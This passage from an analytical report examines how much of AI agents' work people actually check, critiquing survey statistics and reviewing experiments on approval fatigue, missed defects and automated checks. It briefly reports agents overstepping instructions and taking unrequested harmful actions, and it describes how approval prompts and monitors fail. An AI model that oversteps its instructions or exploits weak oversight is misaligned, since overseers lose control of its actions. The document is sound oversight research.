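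| Gillespie | 518 US executives at firms with an AI policy; July 2026 | The firm's approach to approving AI's actions | Respondents | Four bands, from no approval (15%) to approval of every action that is feasible to review (26%) | Zapier, which sells an approval feature |
| Help Net Security | 3,600 decision-makers at firms with revenue above $500 million; published November 2026 | Whether AI can act without routine review or approval | Respondents, for each type of AI | 54% to 59% said yes | Avanade |
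| EY | 1,754 leaders at organisations using agents; July–August 2026 | How many agents human judgement covers | Respondents | 62% said most or all; 23% apply it consistently to every agent | EY |
| Pan and colleagues | 306 people who build agents; July–October 2025 | Steps before an agent needs a user's input; methods of evaluation | Deployed agents | 68% run at most ten steps; 74% use human evaluation | Universities and companies, with gifts from technology and other firms |
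| Epoch AI | 1,106 employed US adults; July 2026 | How far workers edit AI output | Tasks for which a worker uses AI | 66% unchanged or with minor edits | Epoch AI, a research organisation |
| Stack Overflow | 1,100 developers and other professionals; April 2026 | How often they let agents run entirely on autopilot | Respondents | 63% said rarely or never | Stack Overflow |

Five of these surveys give a figure between 62% and 69% for something that sounds like human oversight, if we include the two thirds of agents that Gravitee did not class as fully autonomous. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because the five figures measure different things. A firm whose staff check very little of its agents' work could still count towards all five.

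### What Dynatrace's 69% could mean

Dynatrace's report prominently states that 69% of agentic AI decisions "are currently verified by a human". The paragraph beside this figure, however, states that humans validate agents' decisions "for more than two-thirds of respondents". The first statement describes a share of decisions and the second a share of respondents. The report does not include the survey question, so it is unclear which one Dynatrace measured.

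If the 69% refers to decisions, then presumably each leader estimated a percentage for their own firm and Dynatrace averaged the estimates. That would give every firm the same weight, however many decisions its agents make. Suppose one firm's agents make 1,000 decisions a month and people verify all of them, while another firm's agents make 99,000 and people verify 38%. The average of the two firms' rates is 69%, but people verify only about 39% of the two firms' decisions.

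If the 69% refers to respondents, it is the share of leaders who said that people at their firm verify agents' decisions, not the share of decisions that people verify. If people at those firms verified one decision in ten and those at the other firms verified none, the average rate across firms would be about 7%.

Another result in the report makes the share of decisions harder to believe. Dynatrace asked which measures firms use to validate agents, and only 47% of leaders named human review of outputs, slightly fewer than the 50% who named data quality checks. Even if people verified every decision at the firms that named human review, an average of 69% would require them to verify a lot at the firms that didn't:

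(69 − 47) ÷ 53 = 42% of decisions

The two figures can be reconciled. Leaders picked three to four measures each on average, so if the questionnaire limited the number of choices, some may have left out human review even though their firm does it. They may also have understood verification broadly. Dynatrace describes people validating decisions with data quality checks, reviews of drift (changes in how an AI system performs over time), logs and traces. Someone who looks at a chart of an agent's error rate helps oversee the agent but hasn't examined any of the decisions behind the chart.

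The firms' mix of agents doesn't show what the 69% average measures either. Of the leaders surveyed, 23% said their firm is building only human-supervised agents, 13% only autonomous ones and 64% both. If people verified every decision at firms with only supervised agents and none at firms with only autonomous ones, they would have to verify 72% at firms with both to reach that average. That is possible, but nothing else in Dynatrace's report supports it. Its breakdown by business function covers how far AI or people drive the work, not how much people verify.

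Dynatrace gives a margin of error of ±3.2% at a 95% confidence level. This matches the standard formula for a share of respondents:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share and n is the number of respondents. With 919 respondents, the margin is 3.0 percentage points when p is 69% and reaches its maximum of 3.2 points when p is 50%. If the 69% is instead an average of leaders' estimates, the margin depends on how much those estimates vary. With a standard deviation of 25 points, for example, it would be 1.6 points.

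In every case, the margin covers only the chance that a different random sample of leaders would have answered differently. It doesn't cover the possibility that leaders misunderstood the question or guessed wrongly, and it can't show whether 69% is a share of decisions or of leaders. The sample also doesn't look random. Dynatrace has exactly 100 responses from each of the UK, Germany and Japan, and exactly 50 from each of Canada, Mexico, France and Italy, which suggests it set a target for each country.

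### What McKinsey asked in 2024 and 2026

McKinsey's March 2025 report uses a clearer unit, the share of AI-generated content that employees check before use. Among respondents whose organisations use generative AI, 27% said employees review all of this content. A similar share (30%, according to Wladawsky-Berger, 2025) said employees check 20% of it or less. Respondents in business, legal and other professional services were much more likely than others to say that employees review everything.

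These bands don't give an overall rate. Suppose everyone gave an answer, so that the other 43% of respondents work at organisations that review between 21% and 99% of their content. The average across organisations could then be anywhere from 36% to 76%:

lowest = (27% × 100%) + (30% × 0%) + (43% × 21%) = 36%

highest = (27% × 100%) + (30% × 20%) + (43% × 99%) = 76%

The share of all content that people review could fall outside even this range, because the organisations that generate the most content may review the least of it. McKinsey weights answers by each country's share of world GDP, which doesn't adjust for how much content each organisation produces.

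Some of the 27% may also overstate how much employees review. One of McKinsey's examples of review is checking a chatbot's response before a customer sees it, which would be hard to do for every message from a chatbot that answers within seconds. Some respondents who said "all" may therefore have been thinking of reports or marketing copy. Since the question was about content, a respondent whose firm uses an agent to issue refunds also might not have counted the refunds.

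The 2026 edition can't show whether any of this has changed because, on human checks, McKinsey asked whether firms "have determined how and when model outputs need a human in the loop". A firm that has decided to check one output in 1,000 could truthfully say yes, while a small firm whose owner reads everything but has never written down a rule might say no. McKinsey has also changed its definition of AI use over the years, which further complicates comparisons.

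Tinkoff and colleagues report that "AI high performers" are more likely than other firms to follow a range of practices, including this one. These are firms where respondents attribute at least 5% of operating profit to AI and describe its value as significant. The sample includes only 92 of them, so percentages for this group can have a margin of error of about ten points. The comparison concerns rules about checking, so it isn't evidence that checking more of the work raises profits.

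### How one firm could answer four surveys

The surveys for Gravitee, Zapier, Avanade and EY seem to disagree about how common human oversight is, but much of the disagreement could come from differences in their questions. Suppose a car insurer has 12 agents. Four sort email and chase missing documents without anyone's approval. The other eight settle claims, but a manager must approve any payment above £5,000. In one month, the 12 agents make 50,000 decisions and managers examine 1,000 of them, so the validation rate is 2%.

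| Survey | What the insurer could truthfully answer | Published result it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitee | Four of our 12 agents have no human in the loop | One third of agents are fully autonomous |
| Gillespie | AI acts alone on most tasks, and people step in for high-stakes actions | 30% of executives say this |
| Help Net Security | Our AI can act within defined rules without routine review | 54% to 59% of decision-makers say this or that it needs no approval |
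| EY | Human judgement covers most of our agents | 62% of leaders say most or all |

The insurer would count as an example of widespread oversight in EY's survey and of widespread autonomy in Avanade's, and none of its answers would show the 2%.

Zapier's survey has the most detailed scale. Of the executives, 15% said their company's AI runs without human approval, 30% said people intervene only for high-stakes actions, 29% said people approve most actions, and 26% said people approve every action that is feasible to review manually. Gillespie calls the last answer the heaviest oversight, but whether it is depends on how much review a firm considers feasible. If a bank's agents screen a million transactions a day and staff can review 10,000, the bank could choose that answer with a validation rate of 1%, while a firm that chooses "most actions" has to approve more than half.

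Gillespie also argues that firms in the top band get no better output than those that intervene only for high-stakes work, but the article gives no figures on output quality by band to support this. The article does report that 49% of executives whose firms had experienced problems with AI thought their workplace had too much oversight, compared with 9% at other firms. Gillespie suggests that reviewers may be approving work they have no time to check, or that firms that watch AI closely notice more of its mistakes. If the second explanation is right, a survey could make firms that check carefully look worse than firms that don't.

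Gravitee's figure is a share of agents, so it doesn't depend on how a respondent sums up a whole company. But some agents do far more than others. If the autonomous third made 90% of all decisions, people could have approved at most 10% beforehand, and if it made 5%, they could have approved up to 95%. Gravitee also refers to "no human oversight whatsoever" in its headline, but the release defines these agents as able to act without approvals, so someone could still review their work afterwards.

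The release gives the number of autonomous agents as 2,445,553 out of 7,239,650, or 34%. A survey of 750 people can't produce such exact totals directly, so Gravitee must have scaled up the answers to cover more businesses, but the release doesn't explain how. The result therefore depends on assumptions about firms it didn't survey and on how well respondents knew their own agents. Only 7% of organisations in the survey had named one person as accountable for their agents, so some respondents may well have had no reliable count.

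Avanade's survey covers five types of AI, not all of which are agents. Conversational AI and virtual agents had the highest share, at 59%, and standalone generative tools the lowest, at 54%. Predictive analytics, natural language processing and robotic process automation (software that repeats routine steps) each had 56%. Respondents described what the systems can do, so the figures don't show how often a system acted without review. The figures also combine systems that need no routine review with systems that need no approval to finish a whole process, which may carry quite different risks.

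In EY's survey, "covers" is ambiguous. It could mean that someone approves each of an agent's actions, or that a manager can step in if a customer complains. The drop from 62% to 23% when the question changes to consistent use across every agent suggests that many leaders had partial or occasional oversight in mind. Only 52% said their organisation applies live monitoring to most or all of its agents.

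In EY's survey, 99% of organisations reported an agent problem or near miss in the past year that required intervention or remediation. These include incorrect actions that the organisation blocked before they had any effect, and EY did not measure severity. The figure does not show that people examined the work in each case, because an automatic rule can also block an action. EY says the results are self-reported and are not an audit of whether controls work.

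### What builders of agents report

People who build agents should know more than executives about where their systems stop and wait for a person. Pan and colleagues also publish their full questionnaire, so readers can compare the results with the questions. They received 306 valid responses and based their main findings on 86 systems in production or in a pilot.

Pan and colleagues' figure of 68% comes from the question "how many steps or cycles can execute autonomously until user input is required". Builders of 60 deployed agents answered, and 68% chose ten or fewer, including 47% who chose four or fewer. Pan and colleagues describe this as the number of steps before human intervention. But a user's input might be a password, a missing detail or the next question, rather than a check of the agent's work. The questionnaire also counted other software as a possible "user", and software was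 the main user of 7.5% of the deployed agents.

The number of steps an agent takes before it pauses does not give a validation rate, even if every pause leads to a check. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, including some searches, to draft a contract and then waits for a lawyer. If she reads the contract, she has validated one output out of one, but she may not have examined any of the searches. She could also ignore the contract and ask for a different one, in which case the agent has still stopped after ten steps but she has not validated any of its work.

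The 74% figure comes from a later, optional part of the questionnaire, which builders of only 31 deployed agents answered. They could select any number of methods that gave them confidence in the quality of their system's output. About 23 of the 31 selected at least one manual method. The paper's abstract says these agents depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but the question did not cover which method mattered most. Just over half of the 31 (52%) used a language model as a judge, and 39% combined one with human evaluation.

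The manual methods included expert review, citation checks and red teaming, in which people try to make a system fail. A company that did red teaming before launch but never checked the agent's everyday work would still count towards the 74%.

Interviews for the same study show how much the validation rate could vary among agents that use human evaluation. At one company, engineers themselves carry out the actions an agent recommends, so they probably look at every recommendation they use. Other teams have a language model score the agent's responses, send those with low confidence to experts and check a random sample of the rest. If the model sent 20% of responses to experts and they sampled 5% of the others, people would check 24% overall:

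20% + (80% × 5%) = 24%

Because the samples are small, the standard formula gives a margin of error of about 12 points for the 68% and 15 points for the 74%. That formula is for random samples, but Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through events and a course linked to the University of California, Berkeley, a meetup and professional networks. Builders who worked on several agents could also choose the most developed one. Pan and colleagues recommend treating their findings as qualitative evidence of how teams work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

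### What workers and developers report

Epoch AI's survey has the strongest sample of those in the table. The polling company Ipsos drew the sample from a panel that it recruits by selecting addresses at random, which reduces the risk that only people with a particular interest in AI take part. The survey asked employed adults how much they edited AI's output for each of ten common work tasks, such as analysing data and maintaining records.

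Epoch AI reports that workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits. The detailed figures suggest that people checked far more than the remaining 34%. Workers reported using only 6% of outputs without any changes, making minor edits to about 60% and more extensive ones to 27%. They therefore reported editing at least 87%, and someone who edits a text has usually read at least part of it.

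Editing is still an imperfect sign of checking. As with pull requests, a careful reader may find nothing to change, and a worker who changes the greeting in an email may not have checked the figures below it. The word "outputs" is also imprecise, because workers answered about kinds of task rather than individual documents. Someone who drafts 200 emails a month with AI therefore counts no more for that task than someone who drafts two.

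These results also can't be used as a rate for agents. The survey covered AI of any kind, and in most cases AI did only part of the task and the worker presumably did the rest. A worker is much less likely to edit the changes an agent makes to a database overnight.

JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 and described the survey in *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026). It asked what percentage of the code they had produced for work in the previous month was fully generated by agents, written with some AI assistance or written without any. The question, which JetBrains prints in full, specifies the work, the period and the person. But it is about who wrote the code, so the answers don't measure how much of the agents' code anyone read.

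In an April 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 63% of respondents said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% said they block agents from making system changes without approval. Both figures are shares of respondents, so they don't show how much of the agents' work people check. A developer who never uses full autopilot may manually approve only one command in 50, while one who blocks unapproved changes may have approved a whole category of changes in advance.

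The 63% could also depend on whether it includes people who don't use agents. Stack Overflow calls it a share of "technologists", and 41% of respondents to its question on usage did not use agents at work. If all of those people were counted as never using autopilot, the other 22 points would come from the 59% who do use agents, and only 37% of agent users (22 ÷ 59) would rarely or never use autopilot. Stack Overflow more likely asked only agent users, but a published base would confirm whether it did.

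Stack Overflow's larger annual survey contains even less about actual checking. Libnanews' *Developers* reports that the survey received 30,903 valid responses from 169 countries between 23 June and 5 August 2026. Almost half of respondents said they trust AI when they can easily verify its work, and 6.6% said they trust it for important decisions. These answers describe attitudes rather than behaviour, and a developer who trusts code because she could verify it may skip checking it for that reason.

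The annual survey is large but not necessarily representative. Stack Overflow promotes it mainly through its own website, blog and email list, and Our World in Data points out that respondents chose to answer and aren't a random sample of developers. The April survey recruited in a similar way. *Human input needed* (2026), an invitation on Stack Overflow's blog, asked readers to help "define the new limits of responsibility". Readers who worry about handing over control may have been especially keen to reply, and the wording may have encouraged them to describe themselves as responsible.

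### Why the answers may differ from practice

Managers tend to know their firm's rules better than they know what their staff do. Suppose a firm requires people to verify 69% of its agents' decisions, but staff verify only 70% of those. A leader who knows the rule would report 69%, while the true rate would be 48%. Zapier's own research suggests that such gaps are common. According to the headline of a companion article to Gillespie's, 79% of executives say employees work around their company's AI policies.

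Agent software makes this harder for managers to see. The hotel developer's manager, for example, would have had to look through the settings or logs to learn that the developer had saved a rule for her test command. Some of the leaders in Dynatrace's survey, whose answers produced the 69%, complained that they couldn't see how agents reach decisions, and one compared an agent's behaviour to a "black box".

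Managers can also underestimate how much people check, so we can't treat their estimates as an upper limit. An accountant who rereads an agent's figures before using them may never mention it, because it seems an ordinary part of her job.

Respondents may also give the answer that makes them look good. Few executives want to admit that nobody checks their agents' work. In Zapier's survey, 15% of firms said they let AI run without approval, but if a quarter of the firms that do so had claimed otherwise, the true share would be 20%. Other executives may prefer to appear bold and exaggerate how much their systems can do alone. Avanade's respondents may have had this incentive, since they worked at firms under pressure to move quickly and 87% said that AI projects need faster authorisation to stay competitive.

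People may answer more frankly about others than about themselves. In Avanade's survey, 45% of decision-makers believed that their staff use AI output without checking its accuracy or suitability. The 45% is a share of decision-makers, so it doesn't show how many employees do this or how often. Help Net Security notes that the survey's figures on autonomy also reflect what decision-makers believe.

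The results also depend on which firms were surveyed. Zapier surveyed only companies with a formal AI policy and at least 100 employees, which are probably more likely than others to have rules on approval. If there were equally many companies without a policy, and 40% of them let AI run without approval, the share for all companies would be about 28%. EY surveyed only organisations that already use agents, and Dynatrace surveyed leaders directly involved in developing or running them. Those leaders should be well informed, but they have a stake in the success of the projects they describe. The Dynatrace, Avanade and EY surveys all exclude small businesses, where an owner might check all of the AI's work or have no time to check any of it.

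Most of the companies behind the surveys of managers sell related software or advice. Dynatrace sells software for monitoring agents, Gravitee sells software for governing them, and Zapier sells a feature that pauses a workflow until a person has reviewed it. EY, McKinsey and Avanade advise firms on technology. A sponsor chooses the questions and decides which answers to put in the headline, though a commercial interest isn't evidence that any of these companies altered the results.

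In its headline, Zapier adds the 15% of executives whose firms have no human approval to the 30% whose firms reserve it for high-stakes work, and presents the 45% total as a sign of limited oversight. From the same answers, it could have reported that 85% of firms have some human oversight, or that 55% approve at least most of the actions they can feasibly review. Commercial interests also push the figures in different directions. Gravitee's results make human oversight look alarmingly rare, while Dynatrace's make it look common but dependent on better data, and each company sells a remedy for the problem it describes.

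## Does a recorded approval show that someone checked the work?

An approval in a log shows that someone clicked a button. It doesn't show whether the person examined the work, or whether the examination could have found an error.

Suppose the wholesaler's agent prepares a £9,000 payment to a supplier but gets one digit of the account number wrong. If the approver clicks "approve" while talking on the phone, the firm has a recorded check, but she hasn't examined the payment. If she compares the supplier's name and the amount with the invoice, she has examined it, but she can't find the error unless she can also see the account number and has the correct one to compare it with. The log entry is the same in both cases. Only the comparison with the invoice counts as a validation, even though it couldn't have caught this error.

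Many approval requests leave out information the approver needs to judge the action. Wang and colleagues found that most prompts in the agent products they studied show a single raw command, the least informative format. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of approving `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. The paper analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that weak or absent user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on auto-approve. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, so even a user who read it in full might have approved the action.

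### An experiment with hidden defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured separately what reviewers believed, what they did and what they caught. They asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a blatant defect that made an automatic test fail in two others, and had a silent defect that the tests didn't detect in the last two.

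Participants had to pass the tests before handing in their work, but the researchers told them the tests covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The table shows how many fixed each silent defect.

| What the code had to do | Silent defect | Fixed by |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times in each room | Also merged classes that ran back to back | 1 of 12 (8%) |
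| List who attended each class | Listed a member for only one class, even if they attended several | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Report each machine's current status | Kept the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| Put a waiting list in order without duplicates | Kept a member's first listed request instead of their earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) |
| Merge duplicate tags, ignoring capital letters | Stopped ignoring capitals in the final sorting step | 6 of 12 (50%) |
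| Add up each member's charges and refunds | Ignored the refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| All six tasks | | 28 of 71 (39%) |

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how confident and thorough participants said they had been. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to evaluate the code, such as reading it or running an example. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect.

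Most participants did some checking, but many of their checks could not have exposed the defect. A participant could find the missing refunds by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing whether the total came to zero, but rerunning the example supplied with the task might not reveal them. The next table covers the 71 attempts at tasks with a silent defect.

| Stage reached | Attempts | Share |
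|---|---|---|
| Code passed the compulsory tests | 71 | 100% |
| Participant did some further checking | 65 | 92% |
| Participant checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 56% |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 49% |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 | 42% |
| Participant fixed it | 26 | 37% |

Participants fixed another two defects without a targeted check, bringing the total to 28. A validation rate that counted any further checking would be 92%, more than twice the share of defects that people fixed. In five attempts, participants had output in front of them that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

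Participants' confidence didn't reliably show whether they had caught the defect. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 attempts (79%) where they missed it. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. People who gave themselves higher ratings weren't necessarily more thorough than others, so a manager couldn't use these ratings to rank reviewers.

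Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went into repairing it. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they caught the defect (62% against 43%). Telemetry that measures attention by keystrokes could therefore make the better reviews look less active. Eye movements and heart data did not reliably predict who would catch a defect.

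After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants their results. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, but the share of attempts with some further checking stayed at about 92%. A firm that tracked only its validation rate would have missed this improvement.

The 39% isn't a general detection rate for human review, because it depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose and because participants had little at stake. One said they would check serious work more closely than these tasks, which felt unimportant. Real projects are also much larger than these exercises, which could make defects harder to find.

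### How developers say they review

Interviews suggest that people often choose to check less. Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users. Some described prompting and approving while paying attention only to whether the final result worked. They checked less when they were short of time, when little was at stake or when the AI had done well before.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers oversaw agents by setting limits in advance, planning the work with the agent, watching it run and reviewing the result. The developers found agents' code difficult to review, and some treated test results as a guarantee that it was correct. In the experiment, relying on test results would have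 missed every silent defect. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. The answers add up to more than 100%, so some people evidently chose more than one. A log would record the same approval from someone who skimmed a request as from someone who read it carefully.

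In the same survey, 77% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. People may therefore catch more of the dangerous actions than their average level of attention suggests. But deadlines can override these habits. One interviewee with three hours to deliver described generating code without reading it, testing that it worked and shipping it.

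These are volunteers' descriptions of their own behaviour, and people may be reluctant to admit carelessness. Salerno and colleagues also warn software makers not to treat repeated approvals as a sign of a settled preference, because users may approve out of tiredness or time pressure.

### Approval fatigue and the 97% approval rate

Approval fatigue means that people who face many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 34% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time.

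Anthropic also attributes the 97% approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code to fatigue. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported a rate of 93%. But most commands are probably harmless, and a careful user would approve those too.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 deserve refusal. A user who reads everything and refuses those 30 has an approval rate of 97%. A user who refuses 30 requests at random has the same approval rate, but will stop only about one of the 30 bad ones. The approval rate therefore doesn't measure whether users refuse the right requests. A rise from 93% to 97% is also ambiguous, because it could come from tired users or from agents that make fewer objectionable requests.

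*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) shows how much the approval rate depends on what the agent asks for. In its experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet, went beyond them.

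One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They approved 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the unnecessary ones, or about 73% overall. If only one action in 100 had been unnecessary, the same behaviour would have produced an overall approval rate of about 94%, even though the group would still have refused most of the unnecessary actions. Some approvals of unnecessary actions may also have been reasonable. For example, 88% of the group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers might welcome.

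To test whether people refuse the right requests, researchers need requests whose correct answer they already know. For a test that Anthropic published in August 2026, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

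This is much stronger evidence of careless approval than the 97%. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. The decline within sessions fits approval fatigue, but testers who got through more than 50 prompts may also have been faster and less careful from the start. Anthropic used the results to support replacing these prompts with an automated check by default, so it had an interest in the outcome.

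Showing people fewer prompts may not be enough to make them more careful. In Yan's experiment, a second group saw only ten prompts because an automated reviewer handled the other eight actions. This group approved 46% of the same seven unnecessary actions. A third group set its own rules in advance, saw about 11 prompts on average, and approved 67% of the unnecessary actions that reached it.

In the third group, people had approved 133 of the 148 unnecessary actions the agent carried out. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because Yan recruited extra people for this group after the initial random assignment, and each person's rules determined which prompts they saw. The sessions were also probably too short for much fatigue to develop, since people spent only about two minutes on their decisions.

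### How many errors get through

A firm can combine how much work people check with how many errors they catch:

errors released = error rate × (1 − coverage × detection rate)

Coverage is the share of work that people check, and the detection rate is the share of errors in the checked work that they find and correct. The formula assumes that reviewers choose work to check at random and don't introduce new errors.

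Suppose 5% of an agent's work contains an error.

| Coverage | Detection rate | Share of all errors caught | Work released with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 21% | 3.95% |
| 30% | 90% | 27% | 3.65% |
| 100% | 13.6% | 13.6% | 4.32% |

The firm that checks 30% of its agent's work releases fewer errors than the one that checks 70%, because its reviewers catch three times the share of errors in the work they check. The third row uses the detection rate from Anthropic's test only as an illustration. A firm with that rate could truthfully report that a person approves everything its agent does and still release most of the errors.

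Reviewers have limited time, so raising either coverage or detection often lowers the other. If a team checks twice as much by spending half as long on each item, it catches more errors overall only if its detection rate falls by less than half.

Most firms don't check at random. If reviewers pick the riskiest 30% of the work and it contains 60% of the errors, the formula should use 60% in place of coverage. With a detection rate of 90%, the share of work released with an error falls from 3.65% to 2.3%. If the 30% they pick contains only 10% of the errors, the share rises to 4.55%.

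Coverage and detection also have to be measured on the same set of approvals. If a firm estimates detection across all its recorded approvals, the estimate already reflects the approvals that people clicked without reading, so deducting those from coverage as well would count them twice. And the formula counts every error equally, although a wrong digit in a £9,000 payment matters more than a spelling mistake in an email.

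### Measuring how many errors people catch

The most direct way to test whether reviewers check an agent's work is to plant known errors in it and count how many they find. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend this in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, and suggest that a firm give reviewers who miss errors a break, a different task or retraining. The planted errors must resemble real ones, because the share of people who fixed a defect in *Looks Fine to Me* ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the defect. The firm must also make sure that a planted error does no harm if the reviewer misses it.

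Small tests with planted errors give only a rough estimate of how many errors reviewers catch. If reviewers find 12 of 20, the detection rate is 60%, with a 95% margin of error of about 21 percentage points. Reviewers who know they are being tested may also look harder than usual.

Review time is easier to measure but harder to interpret. Someone who approves a 400-line change in four seconds hasn't read it, but a long wait before approval doesn't show that they have. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for patterns instead, such as review times that fall while approval rates stay constant, or that don't rise when the work becomes more complex. They also suggest tracking how often reviewers disagree with the agent. A decline may only mean that the agent has improved, so a firm would need planted errors or an audit to tell whether reviewers are checking less carefully.

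Later reversals provide evidence from real mistakes. A firm can count the approved refunds that it had to claw back, or the approved code changes that developers later undid, and compare them with the errors that reviewers caught:

apparent detection rate = errors caught at review ÷ (errors caught at review + errors found later in approved work)

If reviewers caught 30 errors and another 20 were found later, the reviewers appear to have caught 60% of errors. If a further 50 errors in approved work were never found, the reviewers actually caught only 30%. Some approvals are also reversed for reasons other than error, such as a customer changing their mind. A firm can get a better estimate by having experts re-examine a random sample of approved work, since they may find errors that nobody has complained about.

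All these methods monitor employees as well as agents. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers may use the data to judge staff performance, and that reviewers may change their behavior to score well. For example, a reviewer who knows that fast approvals look bad can leave the window open longer before clicking.

### What a falling rate means

If people approve a smaller share of an agent's actions each year, they may be saving their attention for the actions that matter or losing control of the agent. Anthropic disagrees with Mitchell and colleagues about which is more likely.

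In Claude Code's logs, experienced users auto-approved actions more often than less experienced users, but also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic takes this as evidence that people can oversee an agent by monitoring it and stepping in when necessary, and that requiring approval for every action may add friction without improving safety.

The test with planted commands supports the second part of this argument, because it suggests that people who must approve everything may catch very little. Anthropic also compared sessions from May and June 2026 its safety systems had flagged for review. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the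 risk in ordinary use.

Both comparisons involve an automated check, which blocked 89% of the planted commands. They are good evidence that approval prompts can work badly, but they don't show that a person monitoring an agent will notice when something goes wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people can do this for long. Mitchell and Ghosh work at the AI company Hugging Face. Passi works at the research institute Data & Society and also co-wrote the interview study with Dhanorkar. Mitchell and colleagues build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when it fails. They cite research on lost skills, reduced vigilance and excessive trust in automated systems, and early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who write essays with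 a language model. They also describe a possible feedback loop, in which developers train agents on hasty approvals and the agents learn to produce work that is easy to approve without careful checking.

They reply to Anthropic that stepping in at the right moment requires the alertness and skill that people lose when they stop taking part. The pace of the work also makes it harder to step in. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the Australian government, lists ways that systems of several agents can fail, including oversight becoming overloaded faster than people can intervene.

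Much of Mitchell and colleagues' evidence comes from other kinds of automation, studies of chatbots or people's accounts of their own experience. It gives good reason to worry about agents, but it doesn't measure how much worse people become at overseeing them over months or years. Anthropic's interruption data may be evidence to the contrary. Anthropic also wants agents to stop and ask when they are uncertain, which would reduce the need for constant vigilance. Mitchell and colleagues consider a similar objection, that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions, and to authorise them the user has to follow a plan as it unfolds.

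*Looks Fine to Me* gives each side some support. Participants with more experience of agents were no better at fixing silent defects, which counts against the idea that experience alone improves people's sense of when to intervene. Better programmers did catch more (57% for advanced programmers and 17% for beginners), though the groups had only seven and six people. If long use of agents erodes programming skill, as Mitchell and colleagues fear, people would probably catch fewer defects.

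A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, which fits Anthropic's account of experienced users, but the effect may not have lasted long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people.

The two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest. Mitchell and colleagues recommend asking for approval only when a decision needs human judgement, grouping related actions for review and automating checks that don't need a person. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It also concedes that its automated check is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully. In an earlier test, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions.

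Both could therefore accept a lower validation rate, but only if the remaining checks caught enough errors. Suppose a firm requires staff to approve all work, and they catch 13.6% of errors. If the firm then checks only a random 20% of the work, reviewers would have to find 68% of the errors in that sample to catch as many as before. If their detection rate stayed at 13.6%, they would catch only 2.7% of all errors. The firm could plant errors before the change and every few months afterwards to see whether reviewers became more careful with less to check, and whether they stayed that way.

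## Why do rates differ between business functions and between firms?

How much of an agent's work people check depends partly on the type of work. A programmer can review a change before it becomes part of a product, but a customer who asks a chatbot about a late parcel expects an answer within seconds, which leaves little time for anyone to check it first. Reports from different business functions also use different units and ratios, and few of the ratios measure checking directly. Firms in the same function can differ just as much, because they have different proportions of low-risk and high-risk work and count different things.

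### What each function counts

| Function | Natural unit | When a check usually happens | Ratio that firms tend to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Proposed change | Before the change merges | Share of merged changes that someone reviewed |
| Customer service | Conversation | After the agent hands over, or later in a sample | Resolution or escalation rate |
| Finance operations | Invoice, expense or payment | Before the money leaves | Straight-through or "touchless" rate |
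| Legal and professional work | Document or piece of advice | Before a professional signs or sends it | Usually a rule about sign-off, with no rate |

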